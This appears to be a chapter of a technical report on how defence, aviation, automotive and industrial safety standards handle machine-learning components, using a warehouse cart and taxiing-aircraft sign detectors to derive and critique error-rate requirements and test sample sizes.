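The Joint Services guide divides software safety into thirteen tasks but does not discuss AI. In the table, "usable" means engineers can do the task as written, "adaptable" means they need a different kind of evidence, and "empty" means doing the task would reveal little about the model's behaviour. These ratings apply only to the trained model, since all thirteen tasks still work for the ordinary software around it.

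| Task | For a model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the customer's safety management plan | Usable | Responsibilities and contract terms don't depend on the technology |
| 2. Write the developer's safety plan | Adaptable | The plan's list of rigour tasks needs entries for data and training |
| 3. Make a preliminary hazard analysis | Usable | The hazards are those of the whole system |
| 4. Make a functional hazard analysis | Adaptable | Engineers can assign a function to the model but not to modules inside it |
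| 5. Begin the safety requirements analysis | Adaptable | The model needs error limits for stated conditions |
| 6. Analyse system and subsystem hazards, with Task 209 where it applies | Adaptable | The causes include gaps in the data and wrong labels |
| 7. Finish the safety requirements analysis | Adaptable | Engineers check the requirements against measured error rates |
| 8. Trace requirements to hazards, design and code | Adaptable | The trace can lead to data and tests but not to lines of code |
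| 9. Analyse the code | Empty | The behaviour comes from the trained numbers |
| 10. Plan the tests | Adaptable | Coverage of operating conditions has to replace coverage of code |
| 11. Monitor the tests | Usable | Engineers can witness tests and follow up failures as usual |
| 12. Assess the remaining risk | Usable | An unmet requirement is a risk whatever the technology |
| 13. Manage changes | Adaptable | Retraining can change any of the model's answers |

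Only one task of the thirteen is empty, but it is the one that separates level 1 from level 2.

In task 6, the authorities tell engineers who calculate a fault tree to set the probability of software failure to one, which shows how much the system depends on the software. This instruction suits learned models particularly well because engineers can follow it without knowing how accurate the model is. For the cart, it means assuming that the vision model misses every worker, so that only the scanner protects them. If the scanner's own miss rate is too high, the cart needs another safeguard.

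Other instructions need more work to apply to AI. At levels 1 and 2, the guide requires tests with abnormal inputs, such as out-of-range values, numbers close to zero and faulty messages. The equivalents for a camera include glare, a dirty lens and a frozen picture. Unlike the limits of a numerical variable, the ways an image could be unusual are impossible to list completely.

At levels 1 to 3, the team also has to rerun every test of a safety function that has changed. Good partitions between modules keep this manageable in conventional software, but a model has no such partitions. If the developers retrain it to detect kneeling workers, it may get worse at detecting standing ones, so the team has to test it on all workers again.

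The authorities let programmes tailor the detailed task list if both the customer and the developer approve. They recommend changing the levels at which a task applies rather than its wording. A programme could drop the code walkthrough for a model this way, but it would still have to write its own tasks on data and training, which the list lacks.

### Proposals for AI-specific rigour

Nagy has since written a set of such tasks for the Navy. According to Green's summary, the fourteen tasks cover five stages of development: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Each task consists of questions or considerations that help developers judge the model's safety and reliability. More tasks apply when a programme needs more confidence in the model's behaviour. Green does not name the individual tasks.

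The stages closely follow the standard's headings, with design and code now referring to the algorithm. Data has no stage of its own, which is surprising given how much of a model's behaviour comes from it, although tasks in the other stages may cover it.

Nagy and colleagues also offer a working definition of the functions that need special treatment. A function counts as an "AI type" if its developers built the algorithm from approximate data, such as simulations, instead of an equation that accurately describes the physics. It also counts if they built it from a sample of a larger population. The definition is broad enough to include a simple curve fitted to sensor readings, but it also covers a frozen image classifier, which a definition based on nondeterminism would miss.

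The Air Force went further in January 2021, when it drafted MIL-STD-882F as a successor to the standard. The covering letter called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft brought machine learning into the software safety process and defined some AI safety tasks for contractors. It also named an AI criticality matrix and an Artificial Intelligence Criticality Index, but Green reports that these and the level of rigour for AI were still under development.

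*Workforce Development* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) outlines an online course that introduces Defense Department engineers to AI system safety. One lesson covers a third index, the "AI/Machine Learning Safety Function Criticality Index", and another teaches students to identify evidence that a team has completed the rigour tasks for AI. The outline does not give the index's categories or explain how it relates to the one in the 2021 draft.

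AI may not need its own index. The existing one depends on severity and control, and a detector has the same control over the cart whether its developers trained it or wrote it by hand. The tasks attached to each level do need to change. A separate index would make more sense if it accounted for something the present matrix leaves out, such as whether the model keeps learning in service.

### What stands now

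The Defense Department does not appear to have issued MIL-STD-882F. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega said the working group would first have to recommend the revision and the Defense Standardization Council would have to approve it. The Air Force would then publish it in increments, and a further revision, 882G, might follow. The department amended the current edition in 2023, but did so to support its plan to reduce harm to civilians.

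The most recent evidence supports the same conclusion. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited MIL-STD-882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May.

The current edition of the standard allows programmes to use different control categories, matrices and tasks if they get formal approval. A customer could keep the existing index, drop the code walkthrough for the trained parameters, and require data reviews and separate tests for each operating condition in the contract. But each programme then has to invent its own tasks, so two suppliers can claim the same level of rigour after doing very different work.

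### Does more process make a safer model?

A developer could reasonably object that fourteen more tasks may add documentation without reducing the number of people the detector misses. Testers can measure a model's error rate, even though they can't count the undiscovered bugs in a program, so the customer could set a limit on that rate and let the developers work however they like. Advocates of AI rigour tasks also have little evidence that the tasks help. Nagy's team worked out its analyses on fictional robots, which can show that engineers can carry out the analyses, but not that the resulting models are safer.

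The reply is that the measured error rate is only as good as the process behind it. Suppose a detector misses 1 person in 2,000 on a set of test images that contains no kneeling workers. In the warehouse, kneeling workers make up 1 per cent of the people in the cart's path, and the detector misses half of them. Its real miss rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.0005 \approx 0.0055$$

or about 1 in 180, which is 11 times worse than the test result. Someone who compared the test images with the work people do in the aisles would probably have noticed the gap. Reading the network's code would not have helped.

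This reply is convincing for tasks that examine the data, the training or the tests, but not for tasks that examine only the arithmetic. Reviewers who walk through handwritten code can find a particular fault, which a programmer can then fix. A rigour task for a model should likewise be able to find something that would make the team change the data, the model or the system around it. Customers could use this criterion to decide which tasks to pay for.

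The customer also needs to set a limit on the error rate. The Department of Defense describes the rigour tasks as the minimum needed to assess the software's contribution to risk. A team that completes them all and finds that its cart misses half of the kneeling workers has assessed the risk but still has to reduce it.

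## How civil aviation, road-vehicle and industrial standards treat machine learning

If the maker of the warehouse cart's detector also wanted to sell it to aircraft makers and carmakers, the detector would have to meet industrial, civil aviation and road-vehicle standards. All three families of standards predate the widespread use of machine learning. In each, engineers grade a function by the harm its failure could cause, then pass that grade down to the software along with the safety requirements. Committees in all three fields have written or are still writing additional documents for functions that learn from data.

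### Aircraft software and assurance levels

Aircraft makers start with ARP4754, a recommended practice for developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761, which describes the safety analyses. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) gives extra advice on the current edition of the first. Engineers carry out a functional hazard analysis for the whole aircraft, then for each system. They assign each function a development assurance level (DAL) according to the worst effect of its failure, and from this they set levels for the software and hardware that perform it. These are the levels for large aeroplanes:

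| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Highest average probability per flight hour | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | Every condition in every decision (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | $10^{-7}$ | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | $10^{-5}$ | Every statement |
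| D | Minor | $10^{-3}$ | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | None | No requirement |

Engineers apply the probability limits to hardware failures but don't estimate a failure rate for software. Instead, they follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard with 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and none at level E. Regulators accept it as one way to comply with the law.

A system's architecture can lower the level that one of its components needs. Suppose a camera and a learned model guide an aircraft to the runway, and wrong guidance could cause a crash. If nothing else could prevent the crash, the model needs level A. If an independent channel built to level A could prevent it, ARP4754 lets the makers develop the model's channel to a level as low as C.

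DO-178C relies on a chain from system requirements to high-level software requirements, then to low-level requirements detailed enough to code from directly. Testers write tests from the requirements and measure which code those tests run. Code that no test runs indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or an unwanted function. With a learned model, the chain stops at a requirement like "find the runway", as it does in the cart's V-model.

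In 2021, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis meant to explain why engineers could not reliably apply existing standards to AI. Their joint committee then began writing a new standard.

### ARP6983, the aviation standard for machine learning

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft of the new standard, introduces the "machine learning constituent", a machine-learning component that engineers assure as a single unit. The usual system and safety processes continue unchanged above the constituent, while a new process covers the data, training and model checks within it. Ordinary software and hardware elsewhere in the system stay under DO-178C and DO-254 respectively.

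The committee limited the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed. It also set a ceiling of level C. A maker could therefore use the draft for the runway model only if the aircraft had an independent safeguard that justified the lower level. The first issue excludes security and human factors, which separate groups are studying.

The slides equate safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error, but they also describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. A runway model that fails on one approach in 2,000 can be "correct" only if its requirement permits that many failures, so the verdict depends on who chose the threshold and the test data.

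Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Use cases and a study of reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of labelled examples) should follow in mid-2027. The page also describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", although every model within the scope of the first issue is frozen. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, a 2022 article on the process at the standard's core, calls the document AS6983. The prefix has since changed to mark it as a recommended practice instead of an aerospace standard.

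### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, has not waited for the committee. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation regulators in September that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully through the flow-down of requirements. Its own framework sorts AI by its relationship with the human user:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision.
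- Level 1 assists a person who decides.
- Level 2 acts under a person's oversight.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

These levels resemble the control categories in MIL-STD-882E. They measure something different from a DAL, so a Level 1 assistant that warns pilots about terrain could still need a high DAL if the crew had no other source for the warning. EASA also cautions that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough without a workable role, training and a way to recover.

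EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper in March 2024. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes a chapter on adjusting the objectives in proportion to the risk. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 that adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August.

A concept paper can have legal effect even though it is not law. EASA reported in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying the first two papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements a regulator writes for a single project when the general rules don't cover something new.

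In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, as a general framework for AI in aviation. It describes them as its response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the framework to particular parts of aviation. It may well take longer than the first, because the rules EASA plans to amend range from pilot licensing to aerodromes.

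EASA treats AI tools used on the ground more simply. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. Otherwise, an organisation that relies on the output should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

### Road vehicles, with and without a fault

Carmakers use ISO 26262, now in its second edition (2018), to address harm caused by malfunctions. Engineers rate severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and difficulty of control (up to 3), the same three ratings on which Wu and colleagues tested language models. The sum of the ratings sets the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A driverless car has no driver to take control, so the difficulty-of-control rating tends to stay at its maximum, which raises the ASIL.

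The team writes a safety goal for each hazard and derives system, hardware and software requirements from it, each with an ASIL. The standard limits random hardware failures at ASIL D to $10^{-8}$ per hour. For software, the ASIL determines which design and test methods the team should use, much as a DAL does.

ISO 26262 concerns systems that depart from their intended behaviour. ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs without such a malfunction, as when a Tesla drove into a crossing lorry in 2016. Engineers applying it look for "functional insufficiencies", such as a camera's poor performance against a bright sky, and the "triggering conditions" that turn them into dangerous behaviour. They try to make known hazardous scenarios rarer or less harmful and to discover unknown ones, then set a validation target, such as a distance driven without a certain kind of event.

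This standard suits learned components better because it does not assume that a system is safe once it meets its specification. But although engineers can find many of a radar's weak points from its physics, they cannot deduce from a network's design that it will miss people who are kneeling. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds a lifecycle for AI to the other two standards. It covers requirements, data, design, testing and the safety argument, and it leaves random hardware faults and conventional systematic faults to ISO 26262. As a "publicly available specification", it has less consensus behind it than a full ISO standard, and ISO can keep it in that form for six years at most. These documents are not laws, but customers can require them by contract and regulators can accept them as evidence.

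### A stop-sign detector from vehicle requirement to evidence

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) works through the specification's process for a model that detects road signs.

| Step | Result in the example | Work product |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the vehicle's safety | A permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles | Safety requirements for the AI system, with a definition of its inputs |
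| Set requirements on the component | Detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres, limit false detections, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position | The same documents, refined |
| Translate them for the model | A mean average precision of at least 0.90, over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage | Requirements for the model |
| Derive requirements on data | Images representative of the car's camera, only UK signs, boxes drawn around whole signs, equal numbers of each sign, and every viable combination of conditions | Dataset specification and safety analysis |
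| Train and select | Many candidate models, from which the team picks the best trade-off between misses and false alarms | The model and a log of decisions |
| Verify | Tests on images collected by people outside the development team | Verification report and list of known weaknesses |

Anyone can trace a data requirement back to a vehicle hazard this way, and the format suits an audit. The example also shows how much can go wrong between the steps.

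The vehicle requirement is stated in missed signs, but the component requirement is stated in frames. A detector that misses one frame in twenty for every sign would do little harm, because it detects the sign again a moment later. A detector that misses one sign in twenty completely and detects the rest in every frame could also score 95 per cent, but a car using it would drive through junctions. Hawkins notes that the system architect can specify how many frames the vehicle needs for each sign, but the printed requirements don't include that number. The example also omits the permissible number of misses, so a reader can't check the derivation.

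Translating the requirements into mean average precision loses more detail, because this score combines the share of signs the model finds, the share of its reports that are right and how closely its boxes fit. A model could make up for extra misses with fewer false alarms and still reach 0.90. Hawkins accepts that the team has to justify the threshold against all three component requirements, which includes showing that the fit of a box on the screen corresponds to a distance on the road.

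The data come from about 52,000 images of German roads, with 43 classes of sign. The team removes signs that UK roads don't have, but this doesn't add the British signs missing from the German images. The listed conditions give $4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$ combinations, or 74,304 across the 43 classes. Even if half of these were impossible, the rest would average only 1.4 images each. The team fills gaps with artificial fog, glare and rain, and checks samples of the AI-generated images.

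In verification, the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. If the car has to drive in thicker fog than that, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to report the shortfall to the vehicle's engineers, who might bar the car from driving itself beyond a certain level of fog.

### Industrial machinery and safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) is the general standard for electronic safety functions in industry, and ISO 26262 is derived from it. Engineers decide how much a safety function must reduce a risk and assign the function a safety integrity level (SIL).

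| SIL | Functions needed at most once a year: probability of failure on demand | Functions needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

In the earlier monitor calculation, the vision model alone would fail about 1,000 times a year. If the warehouse never closes, that is about 0.11 dangerous failures an hour, or about 11,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. Even with the monitor, which would cut failures to 60 a year, the rate is almost 700 times the limit. Strictly, these limits apply to random hardware failures, but the comparison shows why a factory can't simply replace a certified laser scanner with a camera and a vision model.

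For software, IEC 61508 recommends development techniques for each SIL, such as structured design and particular kinds of testing. These techniques depend on somebody having specified the function and designed the code to perform it. The software tables recommend against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This is not a ban on all AI, though engineers sometimes read it as one, and it gives them no method for a learned detector.

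ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and methods of achieving them. No such set of properties and methods is known for Class III. The report combines these classes with usage levels, which describe what the AI does.

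| Usage level | Role of the AI | A possible example on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety function, and can make its decisions | The vision model triggers the emergency brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model checks whether the scanner's window is dirty |
| B1 | Used in development, where it can make decisions about the function | A model writes the braking code |
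| B2 | Used in development without making such decisions | A model suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model plans routes, and poor routes make the scanner brake more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | A model forecasts when to order new batteries |

The vision model at A1 would probably be in Class II, if the team can show that properties such as robustness to poor light are sufficient and measurable. Moving the model to C, with a conventional scanner as the safety function, greatly reduces the work.

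A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against TR 5469. The same committee is developing the report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still in draft in 2025. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can contain requirements, but it needs less agreement among countries than a full international standard.

### Where UK military and nuclear guidance differs

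The UK Military Aviation Authority's guidance notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (10 October 2025) treats AI as conceptually the same as any other development approach, because the evidence has to support the required level of assurance either way. For a certified aircraft, the applicant agrees an approach with the authority case by case. UK military aviation has no fixed ceiling like the one in the ARP6983 draft. The notice refers applicants to EASA's papers, the SAE and EUROCAE work, and AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for learned components.

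The authority is more direct than its civil counterparts. Developers must define performance targets for AI components and show, with confidence that matches the risk, that the components meet them. If the AI replaces software or a person, the existing targets may serve as a minimum. The authority says it cannot yet prescribe a solution to the problem of low-level requirements that doesn't rely on the system's architecture, so it recommends fixed models with monitors built by traditional methods. It rejects testing as a substitute for development assurance because no one can test every foreseeable condition.

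The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies much more widely, from targeting software to language models used in human resources. Ministry staff must follow it, but if an AI system cannot meet a requirement, they can tailor that requirement as long as they assess and manage the extra risk. For AI components with a major risk or worse, they should record why they chose AI over existing technology. Few civil standards require this comparison, which comes early enough for a team to choose the simpler option. The policy names Defence Standard 00-055 as the primary standard for software, and notes that this standard covers only one kind of AI, machine learning.

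The Office for Nuclear Regulation has so far commissioned research instead of writing rules for AI. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), by the consultancy that Bloomfield co-founded, recommends analysing the whole system around the AI before the AI itself. If a system kept learning in service, according to the study, its developers would have to show in advance that every possible change in its behaviour was safe. Adelard judges this likely to be infeasible in most cases and assumes pre-trained models through most of the study.

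### How the regimes compare

| Regime | How it sets rigour | Numerical targets for a model | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP6983 draft | DAL from the hazard analysis, no higher than C | Yes, as performance thresholds | Excluded from the first issue |
| EASA guidance | Level of AI and safety risk | Yes, but the applicant proposes the figures | Issue 2 covers models trained before approval |
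| ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | ASIL, plus an analysis of insufficiencies | The developer derives them, as in Hawkins | Each change needs analysis and approval, which leaves little room for it |
| IEC 61508 and TR 5469 | SIL, with usage level and technology class | For the safety function, not specifically for the model | IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before each software change |
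| UK military aviation | Existing assurance process, agreed case by case | Yes, with stated confidence | Possible in principle, with "significant certification challenges" |
| JSP 936 | In proportion to risk, with tailoring | Depends on the application | Allowed for, with harms from learning to be managed |
| UK nuclear study | Existing nuclear regulation, applied to the whole system | No fixed figure | Infeasible in most cases, according to Adelard |

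### Supplement the software standards or write separate ones?

The committees disagree most about whether to extend the existing software standards or write new ones for learned components. RTCA has extended DO-178C before, with supplements for model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods that each changed or added some objectives. For machine learning, SAE and EUROCAE chose a separate document, because a supplement would have had to replace the low-level requirements, the trace to code and the code coverage, which make up much of DO-178C. ISO/PAS 8800 is closer to a supplement. It adds an AI lifecycle but keeps ISO 26262 for ordinary faults and reuses the latter's methods of deriving test cases, such as testing at the edges of a permitted range.

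One argument for a supplement is that problems can arise at the boundary between the model and the code around it. Suppose a programmer changes how the cart's software shrinks camera images. The new code meets its specification and the model still passes its tests on the old images, but the cart now misses people because the model receives slightly blurred images. If separate teams follow separate standards, they can each finish their work without finding the problem. The ARP6983 draft reduces this risk by including the model's data processing in the constituent, so that one team has to test the model and its data processing together.

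The case for separate standards seems stronger at the component level, where so little of the old method applies that a supplement to it might encourage teams to fill in forms about code. That case doesn't extend to hazard analysis, for which every regime discussed here keeps a common system-level process.

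## Turning a system safety objective into requirements on a model

Hawkins's stop-sign example doesn't specify how many missed signs are acceptable. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a similar problem with numbers. While an aircraft taxis, a neural network detects No Entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and the system alerts the crew that they are near a restricted area. The system can also brake the aircraft, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis.

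### Where the 1 in 1,000 comes from

The derivation starts from a quantitative safety objective, which is the highest acceptable average probability of a harmful event. Regulators base these objectives partly on accident records. For example, the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), guidance for small aeroplanes, uses the record of light single-engine aeroplanes. In poor visibility, these aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of accidents. That suggests a limit of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour for fatal accidents caused by systems. The FAA assumed that an aeroplane has about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this limit equally among them, allowing each a probability of 1 in a million per flight hour.

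A Minor failure slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload. The limit for such failures is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour, as it is for large aeroplanes. Failures of Pai's alert are rated Minor because pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, and the alert is extra protection in case they are distracted.

The same network can need a stricter assurance level if the system uses it differently. In the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' *Case Study*, a runway-sign detector needs assurance level D if it only advises the pilot, level C if it can also trigger emergency stops that the pilot can override, and level A or B if the aircraft taxis itself.

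### From flight hours to a single sign

Pai puts a malfunctioning alert at the top of a fault tree. He works down through the flight warning system, the braking controller and other hardware to the learned component, which can miss a sign or report one that isn't there. Aviation fault trees normally contain only hardware failures, but Pai includes the learned component because its error rate over the operating domain is a genuine probability.

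Pai assumes that the average flight lasts four hours and involves two No Entry signs. The tree allows the component to miss a sign on 4 in 10,000 flights. This is consistent with giving the component one tenth of the objective, or 1 in 10,000 per hour. Each sign gets half the per-flight allowance, or 2 in 10,000, which Pai states per taxi operation.

The four-hour assumption is questionable because the aircraft taxis for only a small part of that time. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the guidance for large aeroplanes, a failure that matters only in one phase of flight has to meet the limit in that phase, so manufacturers can't average its risk over the whole flight. Under that rule, the objective would be 1 in 1,000 per flight instead of per hour, and the component's allowance would fall to 5 in 100,000 per sign, a quarter of Pai's figure. The FAA doesn't require a numerical analysis for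 Minor failures of large aeroplanes, so the difference may not matter for this alert, but it would matter a great deal for a failure that could kill people.

### Deriving the miss rate

Pai takes the system and its timing from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second (30 knots), the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by six metres per second every second. The system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft travels about 66 of those metres while the pilot reacts and brakes, and covers the other 19 in 1.2 seconds. In that time the component examines twelve images, or about ten a second.

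In each image, the model either detects the sign or misses it. Ordinary code then counts the detections and confirms a sign if there are at least six, in any order. If the model misses the sign in seven images, only five detections remain and the crew gets no alert.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model misses the sign in one image. If the misses are independent, the probability of exactly $i$ misses is $p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$ multiplied by $\binom{12}{i}$, the number of ways to choose $i$ images out of twelve. Adding up the cases with seven or more misses gives

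$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

At a miss rate of 10 per cent, the first term is $792 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.000047$, and the other five add about 0.000003. The total is 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the 2 in 10,000 that Pai allows. The failure probability reaches the allowance at a miss rate of about 12.4 per cent. Pai sets the requirement at 10 per cent and keeps the difference as a margin. Under the FAA's rule for large aeroplanes, a 10 per cent miss rate would use up the whole allowance.

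Pai says that Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when events are rare, and allowed a miss rate of up to 19 per cent with five detections needed to confirm a sign. Putting those values into the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 4 in 10,000, twice the allowed probability.

Pai writes ten requirements, several of which express the same limit in terms of both misses and detections. Without the duplicates, they are:

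| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The learned component | Fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations |
| The counting code | Confirm a sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of 12 images |
| The model in service | Miss the sign in at most 10 per cent of images that contain one, with a true error rate no higher than 12.4 per cent |
| Each set of twelve images | Keep the share of misses to 0.187 or less |
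| The model in testing | Achieve a recall of at least 0.9 |

Recall is the share of images containing a sign in which the model detects the sign, so a recall of 0.9 means a miss rate of 10 per cent.

The limit of 0.187 is hard to reconcile with the rest. Pai gets it by adding the expected number of misses, 1.2, to the standard deviation, 1.04, and dividing by twelve. Applied to a single set of images, the limit allows only two misses, although the counting code can tolerate six. A model with a 10 per cent miss rate will miss three or more images in about one set in nine. The figure would make more sense as a warning level.

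### How many test images the requirement needs

Testers can't observe the model's true miss rate, only its miss rate on the images they test. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

$$\Pr\big(|R - \hat{R}| > \varepsilon\big) \le \delta, \qquad \delta = 2e^{-2\eta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $R$ is the true miss rate and $\hat{R}$ is the measured one. The number of independent test images is $\eta$, the largest acceptable gap between the two rates is $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ is an upper limit on the probability of a larger gap. Solving for the number of images gives

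$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Pai sets $\delta$ at 1 in 1,000. He sets $\varepsilon$ at 0.012, which is half the difference between the 12.4 per cent limit and the 10 per cent requirement, halved for safety. The formula gives a minimum of 26,393 images. If the model misses the sign in 10 per cent of them, the team can be 99.9 per cent confident that the true miss rate is no higher than 11.2 per cent.

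Hoeffding's inequality holds however the errors are distributed, so it may give a larger number of images than a team needs. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would require about 6,800 images. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number under either method.

The images must be independent as well as representative of the operating domain. Twelve frames from the same approach are closer to one sample than to twelve, so the team needs something like 26,000 separate approaches. With about 34,500, it could test the component's requirement directly, because that many approaches without a failure would show, with the same confidence, that the component misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. But a component that failed at the calculated rate of 5 in 100,000 would fail an average of 1.7 times in 34,500 approaches, so a fair test would have to be longer and allow a few failures.

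### When the misses come together

The binomial formula holds only if the misses are independent. A fixed model gives the same answer for identical images, so if all twelve images of a sign were identical, a 10 per cent miss rate would mean missing one sign in ten, 500 times the allowance. Images taken a tenth of a second apart are probably closer to identical than to independent.

Assuming independence also makes very strict objectives look easy to meet. If the allowance were a million times smaller, as it might be for a catastrophic failure, a miss rate of 1.6 per cent would still satisfy the formula. A model that missed the sign in one image in sixty would appear to fail on only 2 approaches in 10 billion, which is not believable.

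Even rare correlation can break the requirement, as a calculation that is not in Pai's paper shows. Suppose that on one approach in 1,000, glare from a low sun raises the miss rate to 50 per cent for all twelve images. On the other 999 the rate is still 10 per cent. The average miss rate is

$$0.999 \times 0.1 + 0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.1004$$

or still about 10 per cent. But at a 50 per cent miss rate, the component fails on 38.7 per cent of approaches, even if the misses are independent within each approach. The overall failure rate is therefore

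$$0.999 \times 0.00005 + 0.001 \times 0.387 \approx 0.00044$$

or 4.4 in 10,000, more than twice the allowance. Glare causes almost nine in ten of these failures. Even a model that never missed a sign on a clear approach would leave the component over the limit.

The recall test would probably not reveal the problem. About 26 of the 26,393 test images would have glare, and they would add about eleven misses to the roughly 2,639 the team would already expect. That total typically varies by about 50 by chance.

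### Pai's defence of the assumption

Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, so they don't meet the binomial model's independence condition. He argues that this doesn't invalidate the requirements, because he uses the model only to set them. The learned component is at best consistently right and at worst consistently wrong, and random errors lie between the two. In his view, the requirements meet the objective by construction. Engineers must then verify the component against all ten requirements using realistic, correlated data, without relying on the binomial model again.

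This is a sound rule for verification, but only because the list includes the limit of 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations. A team that tests against that limit on enough real approaches will find the glare problem. A recall of 0.9 is a useful target for developers, but meeting it does not show that the component meets its safety objective. If the model in the glare example missed 9.9 per cent of signs on clear approaches, it would pass the recall requirement and still fail more than twice as often as Pai allows.

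Pai assumes that the camera works, the data arrive uncorrupted and nothing else in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. He notes that the miss rate may change if operating conditions drift. He does not cover robustness, meaning how well the model copes with disturbed or abnormal images, but suggests reserving part of the 12.4 per cent for such failures. He gives reasons why the method should be valid but leaves full validation to future work.

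The architecture also limits how far the example extends, because the alert depends on a single channel, with no second detector to catch a miss. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) suggests that a single learned channel may be acceptable where safety requirements are minimal, but probably not where they are moderate or higher. It also notes that engineers have no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rates of learned components.

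### The general procedure

The same steps can work for other detectors:

1. Rate the severity of the harm and set an objective for the whole system.
2. Divide the objective among the components using a fault tree.
3. Convert the component's share into a rate per use, such as per sign or per person in the path.
4. Work out which patterns of model errors make the component fail.
5. Solve for the permissible error rate, first assuming independent errors and then allowing for conditions that cause several at once.
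6. Choose a metric, a margin and a sample size.
7. Test the whole component on realistic sequences of inputs.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) combines a hazard and operability study with a fault tree for the first two steps. Engineers can work down the tree to allocate a target, or up the tree to check whether the components together meet the objective. Developers may need to retrain the model several times before it meets its allocated target.

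The conversion in step 3 can make a target much stricter. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) derives a limit on a learned component's errors from the hourly failure limit for its safety integrity level (SIL) and how often the system calls on it. In the busy warehouse from the earlier monitor calculation, the cart meets a person in its path about 114 times an hour. The upper limit for SIL 1 is 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so a detector acting alone can miss a person in at most about 1 in 11 million encounters.

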